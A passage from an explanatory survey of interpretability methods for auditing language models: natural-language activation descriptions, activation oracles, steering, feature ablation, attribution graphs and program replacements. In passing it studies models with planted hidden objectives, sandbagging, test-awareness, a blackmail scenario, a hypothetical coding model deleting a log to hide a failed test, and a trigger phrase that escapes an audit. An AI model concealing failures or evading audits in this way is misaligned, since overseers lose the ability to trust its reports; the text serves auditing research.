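The score would matter less to auditors if the descriptions still helped them predict behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with edits to prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts like this one and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808 with NLA descriptions added. SAE features didn't help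 either. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly identified the causal link for only 3 of the 479 edits that had a real effect.

Some descriptions made the reader's judgments worse. Gemma once entered "xqc" as a tool's channel name, which it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's description was about famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, and this led Opus to the wrong cause. NLA descriptions also lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654.

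Karvonen and colleagues suggest that NLAs did better on the hidden objective because training a model to have a quirk leaves an anomaly in its activations, which stands out when nothing in the prompt accounts for it. An ordinary mistake usually comes from something in the prompt, and a description that includes this among other things doesn't show that it was the cause. If they are right, the success rate of 12 to 15 per cent may be too high an estimate for objectives that a model acquires without anyone planting them.

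### What steering can and can't show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a good reply to part of the objection, because they also tested descriptions by acting on them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of the line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference, Δ = *ĥ*_edited − *ĥ*_original, to the model's activation at that one token:

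*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

A second experiment avoids the concern that adding anything related to mice might make a model write "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The NLA's text mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and steered with the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. This matched the description, which had implied that the model would behave differently if it took even numbers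 to be penalised. The behaviour itself was fragile, though, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

These experiments weaken the claim that auditors cannot test the important cases. Steering requires only a description definite enough to imply what will happen when someone changes the state, so auditors can use it without a record of what the model really believed. An NLA makes it easy to produce the change.

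Šekrst and Geld accept the results but credit the steering rather than the reconstruction score. They also offer a weaker reading of the second experiment, in which the added vector may have worked like an extra line in the prompt about a penalty for even numbers. In that case the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, since all three would respond to steering in the same way. They raise the same problem for awareness of being tested. The experiments show that some state differs between tests and real use, but a state that only tracked the format of a benchmark would produce the same results.

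Because the researchers made the vector from two pieces of text, it might push the model towards "penalty" even if the original activation had contained nothing about rewards and the NLA had invented that part. A random vector doesn't control for this. A more informative test would be to edit a statement that the auditor knows is a confabulation and steer with the resulting vector, or to apply the "penalty" vector at a token where the descriptions don't mention rewards. If steering worked equally well in those cases, the original result would show that the reconstructor makes good steering vectors, but not that the description was true.

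I expect motives to be the hardest to settle this way. In the rigged tool case, the word "deception" could describe either a model that planned to mislead the user or one that noticed a mismatch.

### Asking questions about an activation

An auditor can ask a model questions about an activation instead of reading whatever description an NLA produces. *LatentQA* introduced this task and trained a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, researchers can create these pairs by putting an instruction in a system prompt, taking activations from the conversation that follows, and writing questions and answers about the instruction. Later versions with broader training are called activation oracles. An auditor can use them to ask about only the property that matters, and the answer can be a single word.

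However, the answer depends on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into question-answering models and found that simple rewordings moved their scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. In a test of whether a model was deliberately underperforming, one wording was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second suggests an answer, and a model that can't read the activation may accept it. An NLA's mention of ethical concern is better evidence when no question has suggested it.

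Activation oracles also confabulate. *LatentQA*'s approach trains on questions with known answers, but auditors ask about things for which no training answers existed. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle that read the tokens just before a model's response could barely predict which of two answers the model would give (AUROC 0.55). When asked for the result of an arithmetic problem, it made up numbers unrelated to the problem.

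Denamganaï compared both kinds of reader on the task of picking the true account of a conversation from among similar but false ones. On a scale where 0 is the score with mismatched evidence and 100 is perfect, a language model scored 12 with NLA descriptions of Qwen's activations and about 25 with descriptions of Gemma's. It scored 19 with an oracle's answers and at least 92 with the transcript.

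A short answer, such as a bare "yes" from an oracle, is harder to judge than a page of text that is mostly wrong, because it gives the auditor nothing else to check. An NLA's description includes statements about the source text that an auditor can check, and the number of errors among them gives some idea of how far to trust the rest.

### Reading a description line by line

Suppose that a coding model finishes a task and then deletes a log file that nobody asked it to delete. An auditor runs an NLA on the token where the command begins and gets this invented description:

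> This is a shell script that tidies up after a test run. The user, Marcus, wants the old logs removed. The model is deleting the log to hide a failed test from the reviewer. A file name comes next.

| Statement | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The script tidies up after a test run | Read the transcript | True |
| Marcus wants the old logs removed | Read the transcript | False: there is no Marcus and no such request |
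| The model is hiding a failed test | Change the situation and run the model again | Unknown |
| A file name comes next | Read the model's output | True |

The auditor can check every statement by reading except the one that matters. Šekrst and Geld recommend separating statements like this one from those that only identify the state, and marking them as hypotheses until they have passed a test. They would also report how often the checkable statements are false, and assume that the others are wrong at least as often. Three statements, one of them false, are too small a sample to estimate that rate, so the auditor should count errors over a few hundred descriptions.

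Next, the auditor can look for the same statement at neighbouring tokens and in fresh descriptions of the same token, and then in control transcripts where the model deletes a log although every test has passed. Say that descriptions mention hiding something in 20 per cent of the controls, and in 60 per cent of transcripts from models trained to conceal failures. The statement is then three times as likely if the model is concealing a failure. By Bayes' theorem,

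odds after reading = odds before × 0.60 / 0.20

If the auditor initially put the chance of concealment at 5 per cent, the updated estimate is about 14 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, since planted behaviours tend to be easier to detect than natural ones.

A 14 per cent chance is more than enough to justify running the model again, which is cheap. Karvonen and colleagues spent one or two dollars on each full investigation, not counting the cost of running the model under study. The auditor could repeat the task 30 times with a failing test and 30 times with every test passing. If the model deletes the log in 24 of the failing runs and 23 of the passing runs, concealment is a poor explanation. If it deletes the log in 24 of the failing runs and only 2 of the passing runs, the failure evidently affects the deletion, but the model might still be clearing away logs of failed runs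 as clutter. Removing every mention of a reviewer from the prompt would help to distinguish concealment from tidying.

An auditor can't test some suspicions by removing part of the prompt. For these, Šekrst and Geld suggest the method from the rhyming experiment as a routine check. The auditor edits the statement and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score never supported the statement. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two activations and see whether it behaves as the statement implies.

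An auditor can't describe every token of a long transcript. At about 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript would produce some five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything longer impractical. Bazzani and Mossing instead described the average of many neighbouring activations. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model had fabricated a result, because the signal was present throughout the fabricated passage. But it made it harder to find a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, because that signal was strongest at a single token.

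An auditor can instead read a sample of the descriptions, but then finding no mention of deception is only weak evidence that there was none. If signs of a motive appear in only 1 per cent of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss them about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Something similar happened in a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer. Suspicion of a test appeared in the model's responses more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the remark took up only a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. Even tokens right next to the remark had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

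## Predicting what happens when a feature is steered or removed

An engineer who plans to change a model's behaviour by steering or ablating a feature needs to know how the feature affects the output. Most descriptions cover only the text that activates the feature, so even an accurate description can lead the engineer to expect the wrong result.

### An early test of neuron explanations

Researchers noticed this problem soon after OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues first checked whether the explanations matched when the neurons were active. They randomly sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. The team also searched a large corpus for text that activated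 the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation.

On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the strings that fitted its explanation, and only 50 per cent of the strings that activated it fitted that explanation. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

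Random test passages seldom reveal that a description is too broad. Each of OpenAI's scores used only five random passages, along with five that strongly activated the neuron. Suppose an explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron is active only on "2000". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages reveals the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

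The team then tested whether neurons affect the output in the way their explanations suggest, using an interchange intervention:

1. Give the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

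The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer like this, so they swapped groups. They ranked neurons by the scores of explanations that mentioned a concept, such as numbers or places, and swapped the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent and so on. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, although explanations that mentioned numbers did better. Choosing neurons whose activation tracked the concept's tokens worked far better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. The explanations were therefore little help in finding the neurons that affected the answer.

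These results suggest that someone who edited GPT-2 by choosing neurons with suitable explanations would mostly have done no better than by choosing neurons at random. The results cover only that model and can't show whether any particular explanation is wrong about its neuron's effect.

### Describing a feature by its effect on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, start from the other end and describe which words a feature promotes. Their simpler method is a vocabulary projection. A model's last step multiplies its final list of numbers by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, the raw score that the model then turns into a probability. The projection applies the same step to the feature's direction *d*:

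logits = *W* · norm(*d*)

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. An explainer reads the 50 tokens with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no example passages, but it ignores whatever the later layers do with the feature.

The other method, token change, includes the effects of later layers. The team runs 32 random passages through the model, once normally and once with the feature held at a high activation, and averages the change in each token's logit. The team then gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

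One of their examples is a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war. Together, these facts suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither fact alone would have been enough to predict the other. An engineer who knew only when the feature is active might expect steering it to make the model write about markets.

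Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions predict what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, they steered the model separately with the feature and with two random features. The description passed if a judge model matched it to the right one of the three resulting sets of text, so guessing would succeed one time in three.

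Descriptions based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and those based on output tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6 per cent of the passage-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2 per cent of those from the vocabulary projection. Combining the sources generally did best on both tests, beating the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent for Gemma 2. The only method that the combinations did not beat on the input test was a more elaborate passage-based one, which writes several descriptions of a neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

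The team also read the two kinds of description side by side for 100 features on which both had passed:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They match | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input one | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

For most of these features, then, an engineer with only the input description would not have known the full effect. The team left out features whose descriptions had failed, and the proportion could be different among those.

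Extra words help here because they add a second kind of fact, but length by itself may not help. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer descriptions do better on the input test because they give the sentence writer more chances to hit a trigger, and that concise ones are easier to match to steered text. They didn't vary length separately, so this is a guess.

Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature but that a search has missed. Some SAE features look dead because they are inactive on every passage in a dataset. The team wrote prompts for such features in Gemma 2, using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the seemingly dead features in the main stream of activations that runs between layers, but only 9 per cent of those in SAEs trained on the neuron layers. An engineer who assumes that removing a "dead"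 feature will have no effect may therefore be wrong.

The output test is fairly easy to pass because a judge can match "war" to a text full of battles without knowing how strong the effect is or whether the text still makes sense. Both output methods also rely on tokens, so they can't describe an effect that isn't tied to particular words.

### Effects that no list of words can describe

Many features may have effects of this sort. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports a search for them in the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, without using any text. Liu and Deng projected each feature onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and whether its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". By this standard, about 24 per cent of the features in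 Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B have a coherent effect on words. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer.

When a feature has a coherent word list, the list is a good guide to what ablating the feature will do. In each of 16 comparisons, Liu and Deng removed up to 100 such features and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. They paired each feature with another of similar size that had no coherent word list. Removing the feature with the list caused the larger change in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features with a list, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. But they tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most strongly, where its effect is probably close to its largest.

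Features without a coherent list can still affect attention. Attention heads pick out earlier words by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. A feature can change the query, which affects which earlier words get attention, or the key, which affects how much attention a word gets later. Liu and Deng also removed features whose weights suggested one of these roles. Removing a query feature had a median effect on attention 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a matched feature, depending on the comparison. For key features, the range was 9 to 37 times.

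For instance, a feature might make the model attend to the last place where a program set a variable, whatever the variable's name. Its vocabulary projection would be a jumble of unrelated tokens, and an engineer could easily conclude that removing the feature is harmless. A useful description would have to include the feature's effect on attention.

### How much removing a feature changes

A feature's effect should be easiest to predict when the feature is tied to a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such features wherever they were active in 4,096 passages of web text, then measured the change in the word's logit. As controls, they removed other features of similar strength. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of a model and an SAE family. In 178 of these layers, removing single-word features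 lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the controls.

The direction of the effect is therefore fairly dependable, but its size is often tiny. Ablating features for numbers and digits lowered their token's logit by 0.52 on average. For ordinary nouns, about half of the total, the average drop was 0.06. If the logits of the other tokens stay the same, the odds of the token fall by 41 per cent in the first case (e^−0.52 ≈ 0.59) and 6 per cent in the second (e^−0.06 ≈ 0.94). Only 13 per cent of the noun features moved the logit by more than 0.1, so ablating one would usually be a poor way to stop a model from using the noun.

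The effect also depends on which layer the feature is in. In Gemma 2 2B, with GemmaScope SAEs, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Features in early layers had little direct effect on the word, but removing them disturbed the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as removing late ones did.

The effect of removing a feature may also depend on the SAE. After removing a feature, Cho and colleagues read a prediction straight from the same layer and checked whether the word's rank had stayed within twice its earlier value. With SAEs from the LlamaScope family, the rank stayed within that limit for 96 to 98 per cent of features, which suggests that other features made up for the loss. With GemmaScope, the figure was 62 to 71 per cent for two models and 91 per cent for a third. The two families are built for different language models, which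 may account for some of the difference.

A cleaner comparison used two SAE families on the same Gemma models, with features for the same 627 words. Removing features from the BatchTopK family disturbed later layers more than removing those from the other family. The difference reversed when the team changed only the SAE's activation function, the rule that decides which features stay at zero, so they suspect that some other part of the training caused the original difference. They advise engineers to repeat ablation tests whenever they switch SAEs. A causal explanation should therefore name the SAE it applies to.

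### How consistent the effect is

A single sentence about a feature's effect assumes that the effect is roughly the same everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this assumption. They removed one feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts where it was active. In each, they recorded the change in the logits of all tokens, which forms a long list of numbers, or vector. They scaled each vector to length 1 to get *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and measured how well *n* of them agree:

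*C* = Σ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ₖ) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), summed over all *i* ≠ *k*

If removing a feature shifts the logits the same way in every context, *C* is 1. If it shifts them one way in two contexts and exactly the opposite way in two others, two of the six pairs of contexts agree and four are opposed, so *C* is (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33. Ablation always removes the same direction, but the final effect can differ because later layers process that change together with everything else in the prompt.

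The team studied two groups of features from three SAEs. One group was active in nearly all examples of tasks where the answer depends on the prompt. In one such task, the model reads a series of random words, then part of the series again, and has to copy the word that came next the first time. The other group held facts about which country a city is in, and the team counted only features in this group that had at least eight usable contexts.

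| Features | Number tested | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that depend on the prompt, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 |
| City facts, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 |
| City facts, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 |
| City facts, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 |

Between 14 and 36 per cent of the fact features had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Only three more of the 239 had such effects (some of the 239 are the same feature counted for more than one task). The effects of 74 were diffuse, and those of 159 fitted none of the team's categories.

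Features can be important without having a consistent effect. In one task, the model had to give a label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. Removing nine features together cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others of similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average.

These results are evidence against describing a feature's effect as a list of promoted words, but a better one-sentence description might still work. If a feature helps copy whatever followed an earlier phrase, its effect on the logits has to differ between a prompt about apples and one about cars. The description "promotes the word that came next last time" could be true in both prompts, yet the effect would still count as inconsistent on Hoang and colleagues' measure. This explanation fits the fact features less well, because a feature for France might be expected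 to do much the same thing in every prompt about France. The study covers one layer of one small model, and its categories depend on chosen cut-offs, so the exact counts may not carry over to larger models.

### What a causal explanation has to contain

To support a decision to steer or ablate a feature, a causal explanation needs to cover what activates the feature, how changing it affects the output, in which contexts that effect holds, and what else the change affects.

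Even identifying the inputs that activate a feature takes more than reading passages where it is active, since those passages also contain words that did not help activate it. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) trace which earlier words contributed to a feature's activation through the attention heads, and hide the other words before an explainer sees the passage. They also read connections between features directly from the weights. Because some strong connections do not hold in context, they keep a word in a description only if the feature is active on it when the model runs. They have no such check for the output words they read from the weights, and they treat those words as optional.

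Suppose that a company wants its coding assistant to give more security warnings, and an engineer steers the invented "software vulnerabilities" feature upward. The engineer tests 100 requests of each of four kinds:

| Kind of request | Responses with a warning before | After |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 30 | 70 |
| Web code in Python | 20 | 50 |
| Questions about security advisories | 60 | 62 |
| Cooking and other unrelated subjects | 0 | 16 |

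On average, steering adds 22 warnings per 100 responses. That sentence is true and would support a decision to steer everywhere, which would put warnings about software into one in six answers about cooking. Say the engineer also finds that fewer of the C programs compile. The causal explanation might then read:

This feature activates on words that name a software flaw, whether in an advisory or a code comment. Steering it to twice its highest observed activation raises the share of responses with a security warning from 30 to 70 per cent for C code and from 20 to 50 per cent for Python web code. The steering hardly affects answers about advisories, but it adds irrelevant warnings to 16 per cent of answers on other subjects and lowers the share of C programs that compile from 90 to 84 per cent.

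With this explanation, the company could decide to steer only when the request contains code, and could weigh the extra warnings against the broken programs. A company whose product accepts only C code would not need the explanation's sentences on Python, advisories and other subjects.

The explanation doesn't cover removing the feature (ablation), which would need its own tests. If other features can compensate for a missing one, as they seem to in the LlamaScope SAEs, removing a feature may have very little effect even though adding more of it has a large effect.

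The number of contexts tested matters too. If steering backfires in 5 per cent of contexts, an engineer who tests ten will miss the problem about 60 per cent of the time. Testing 64 lowers that to about 4 per cent.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A causal explanation can also cover a whole chain of features. Anthropic's best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the whole sentence.

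To find out, Anthropic's researchers drew an attribution graph, using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025). The first step is to train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neuron layers. As in an SAE, only a few of its features are active at a time, but each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a substitute model whose steps are easier to interpret.

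For each prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the substitute and the original, and they copy the original's attention patterns. Every remaining connection between two features is then a simple product:

contribution of *s* to *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the earlier feature and *w*ₛₜ is the weight between the two on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. The full graph can have millions of these connections. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, at the cost of 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

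*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting graph. "Dallas" features lead to "Texas" features, and the word "capital" leads to features that make the model say a capital. Both groups feed into features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path to "Austin" that skips the "Texas" features, so the model seems to reach the answer both by two-step reasoning and from memory.

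The researchers tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals. In the best-known test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

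The swap is good evidence that the answer depends on a representation of the state. On its own, it doesn't rule out that California features push the model towards "Sacramento" regardless of the question, which is similar to the worry about steering with edited NLA text. The suppression tests make this less likely. One could also test it by switching on the same features in a question about a state's largest city, where the answer should become "Los Angeles".

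The graph remains a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the substitute. In an 18-layer test model, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original for only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The error terms force the two to agree on the prompt under study, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that two models can give the same answer by different means. The error terms are also uninterpreted, so the graph doesn't explain anything that passes through them. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why.

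Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer when they intervene, which guarantees that certain effects on earlier features match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in what the model writes, such as "Sacramento". They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases they published capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. An auditor trying to explain one worrying response would probably not get an explanation as clear as the one in the "Sacramento" example.

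### Matching each claim to its evidence

The claims so far, from "active on days of the week" to "uses Texas to reach Austin", fall into three kinds that statisticians distinguish. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction, known as the causal ladder, to interpretability. An association claim is about what occurs together. An intervention claim is about what happens, usually on average, when someone changes something. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence for an association claim doesn't support an intervention claim, and evidence for an intervention claim doesn't support a counterfactual one.

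Here is the ladder applied to the "software vulnerabilities" feature:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association: the feature is active on text about flaws | Correct predictions on new passages | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Intervention: ablating it reduces warnings on C code | Ablation on a sample of C requests, with other features removed as a control | Other kinds of request, and whether other features do the same job |
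| Counterfactual: in Tuesday's conversation, the model would have warned the user if the feature had been stronger | The same conversation, run again with the feature turned up | Every other conversation |

The detection, fuzzing and simulation scores from earlier sections are all evidence of association. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers often use such evidence for stronger claims, for example by treating a description that predicts a feature's activation as proof that the feature represents the concept described. In their example, activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal, in which case editing the later layer would not affect refusal. If editing it does change how often the model refuses, researchers can claim to have found a cause for the prompts tested, but not for new jailbreaks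 (prompts designed to get around refusals).

The average effect of removing a feature doesn't show how the removal affects a single response. Suppose that ablating a feature reduces harmful responses from 40 to 30 in 100. The ablation might have stopped 10 harmful responses and caused none, or stopped 25 and caused 15 new ones. A company choosing a default setting may care mostly about the total, while someone investigating one harmful response needs to know how the ablation affected that response.

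Unlike a doctor with a patient, an engineer can rerun the same model on the same prompt with one activation changed and any randomness held fixed. This shows what a precisely stated change does on that prompt. It doesn't settle a claim such as "the model would have refused if it hadn't taken the request for a game", because nobody knows which change to the activations would remove that belief and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled examples that vary the relevant concept. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no analysis of them can show which of the two a feature tracks.

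## Replacing components with programs and proving bounds

Researchers can test an executable explanation by running it inside the model in place of the component it explains. This shows how good the explanation is on the texts they try. If they can also bound the explanation's error, they can prove claims about every input in a range, as the most demanding safety decisions require.

### Attention heads as Python programs

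For each token in a text, an attention head computes weights that set how much the token draws on itself and on each earlier token. These weights add up to 1. The weights for a whole text form a matrix *A*, with one row for each token. Hayes and colleagues recorded these matrices for every head in four language models run on simple children's stories. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest weights, and Claude wrote a Python program that takes a text and returns a predicted matrix *Â*. They then showed Claude the examples on which the program had done best and worst, and let it revise the program once. The library of 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150.

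The score for a program is its overlap with the head, known as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ min(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ) / Σ max(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ)

Suppose that at one token the head puts 0.7 of its attention on the first word, 0.2 on the previous word and 0.1 on the token itself, while the program puts everything on the first word. The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Since both rows add up to 1, the score equals *m*/(2 − *m*), where *m* is the share of attention that the program puts in the right place. A score of 0.79 therefore means that about 88 per cent of the attention is in the right place.

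The best program in the library for each head scored an average of 0.69 in GPT-2, 0.74 in TinyLlama and 0.79 in Llama-3B (the paper's appendix gives lower averages for the first two, 0.61 and 0.67). The fit was much worse for BERT, an older model whose heads can also attend to later words. For 95.8 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. In TinyLlama, programs averaged only 0.28 on the heads they were written for. Claude's attempts to explain individual heads mostly failed, but one of the 704 attempts usually fitted. Many of the successful programs are very simple and send nearly all attention to the first word.

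Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best-scoring heads. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the actual next words. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent, so the typical probability of the correct next word fell by about 14 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests stayed about the same with 30 to 40 per cent of the heads replaced. Each test had only 200 questions, however, so a loss of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

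As a control, the team replaced heads with programs of the wrong kind, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first word. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent by the time 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced. Deleting the same heads did far less damage. Acting on a false explanation of a head can therefore do more harm than removing the head with no explanation at all.

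In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the right programs also did better than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, deletion did just as well for the first quarter of the heads, and the programs did better only after that. The team suspects that these heads mostly attend to the first word and contribute little. Successfully replacing such a head with a program shows that the program is harmless, but it's poor evidence that the program has captured anything the head does for the model.

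A program also explains only which words a head attends to. The model's own weights still determine what the head copies from those words and what later layers do with it.

### Why a successful swap says little about rare inputs

Overlap and perplexity are averages over ordinary text. Suppose a head follows its program except on one text in 100,000, where a trigger phrase makes it attend to something else. Even if the program is completely wrong on that text, its average overlap score falls by at most 0.00001. If replacing the head with the program also adds 10 to the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right word) on every word of that text, perplexity over all texts rises by about 0.01 per cent. Both changes are too small to notice beside an increase of 16 per cent.

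The swap would also remove the dangerous behaviour from the model under test, because the program has no branch for the trigger phrase. An auditor who studied that model would find nothing wrong, even though the original model would still respond dangerously to the phrase. Hayes and colleagues measured perplexity on the same kind of stories that Claude had seen summaries of, so ordinary text of another kind could also reveal differences that their test missed.

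A company could avoid this mismatch by deploying the model with the programs in it. The program would then describe exactly where the head attends, on rare inputs as well as common ones, but the model would be less capable. The company would still have to explain the other heads and the rest of the model.

The alternative is to keep the original component and bound the program's error. For example, the program for the invented "software vulnerabilities" feature predicts an activation of 5 for words about flaws in a code comment and 2 for strcpy, and the engineer's alarm sounds when the real activation is above 4. If the real activation never differs from the prediction by more than 0.8, the alarm is certain to sound for the comment and stay silent for strcpy. If the difference can reach 1.5, the activation in the comment might be only 3.5, and the alarm might not sound. An average error of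 0.1 wouldn't guarantee that it sounds either, because the error on some inputs could be much larger than the average.

### Proving that a model finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns an explanation of a model into a guarantee about its accuracy. Each proof combines a program that computes a number *b* from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that *b* can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers use the explanation to decide which calculations the program can skip. If the explanation is wrong, *b* comes out low and is less useful, but it is still a valid bound, whereas a plausible error in a written description of the model can mislead the reader.

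The team trained 151 small transformers to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single attention head and no neuron layers. Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Since there are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, the team could also run the models on all of them and compare the bounds with the true accuracy, which averaged 0.9992.

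| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Inputs not proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 0.9992 | 13,000 |
| Partial explanation | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.953 | 787,000 |
| Fuller explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 | 5.0 million |

The brute-force proof needs no explanation of how the models work, and it fails only on inputs that the models get wrong. The partial explanation uses the fact that the model has three separate parts: one that determines which numbers get attention, one that determines what the model copies from them, and a direct path from the last number to the answer. Attention averages what it reads, so a mixture of two wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two. Checking inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12 is therefore enough to prove the model right on 5, 20, 40, 12. The proof only has to check inputs with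 at most three different numbers, and it takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

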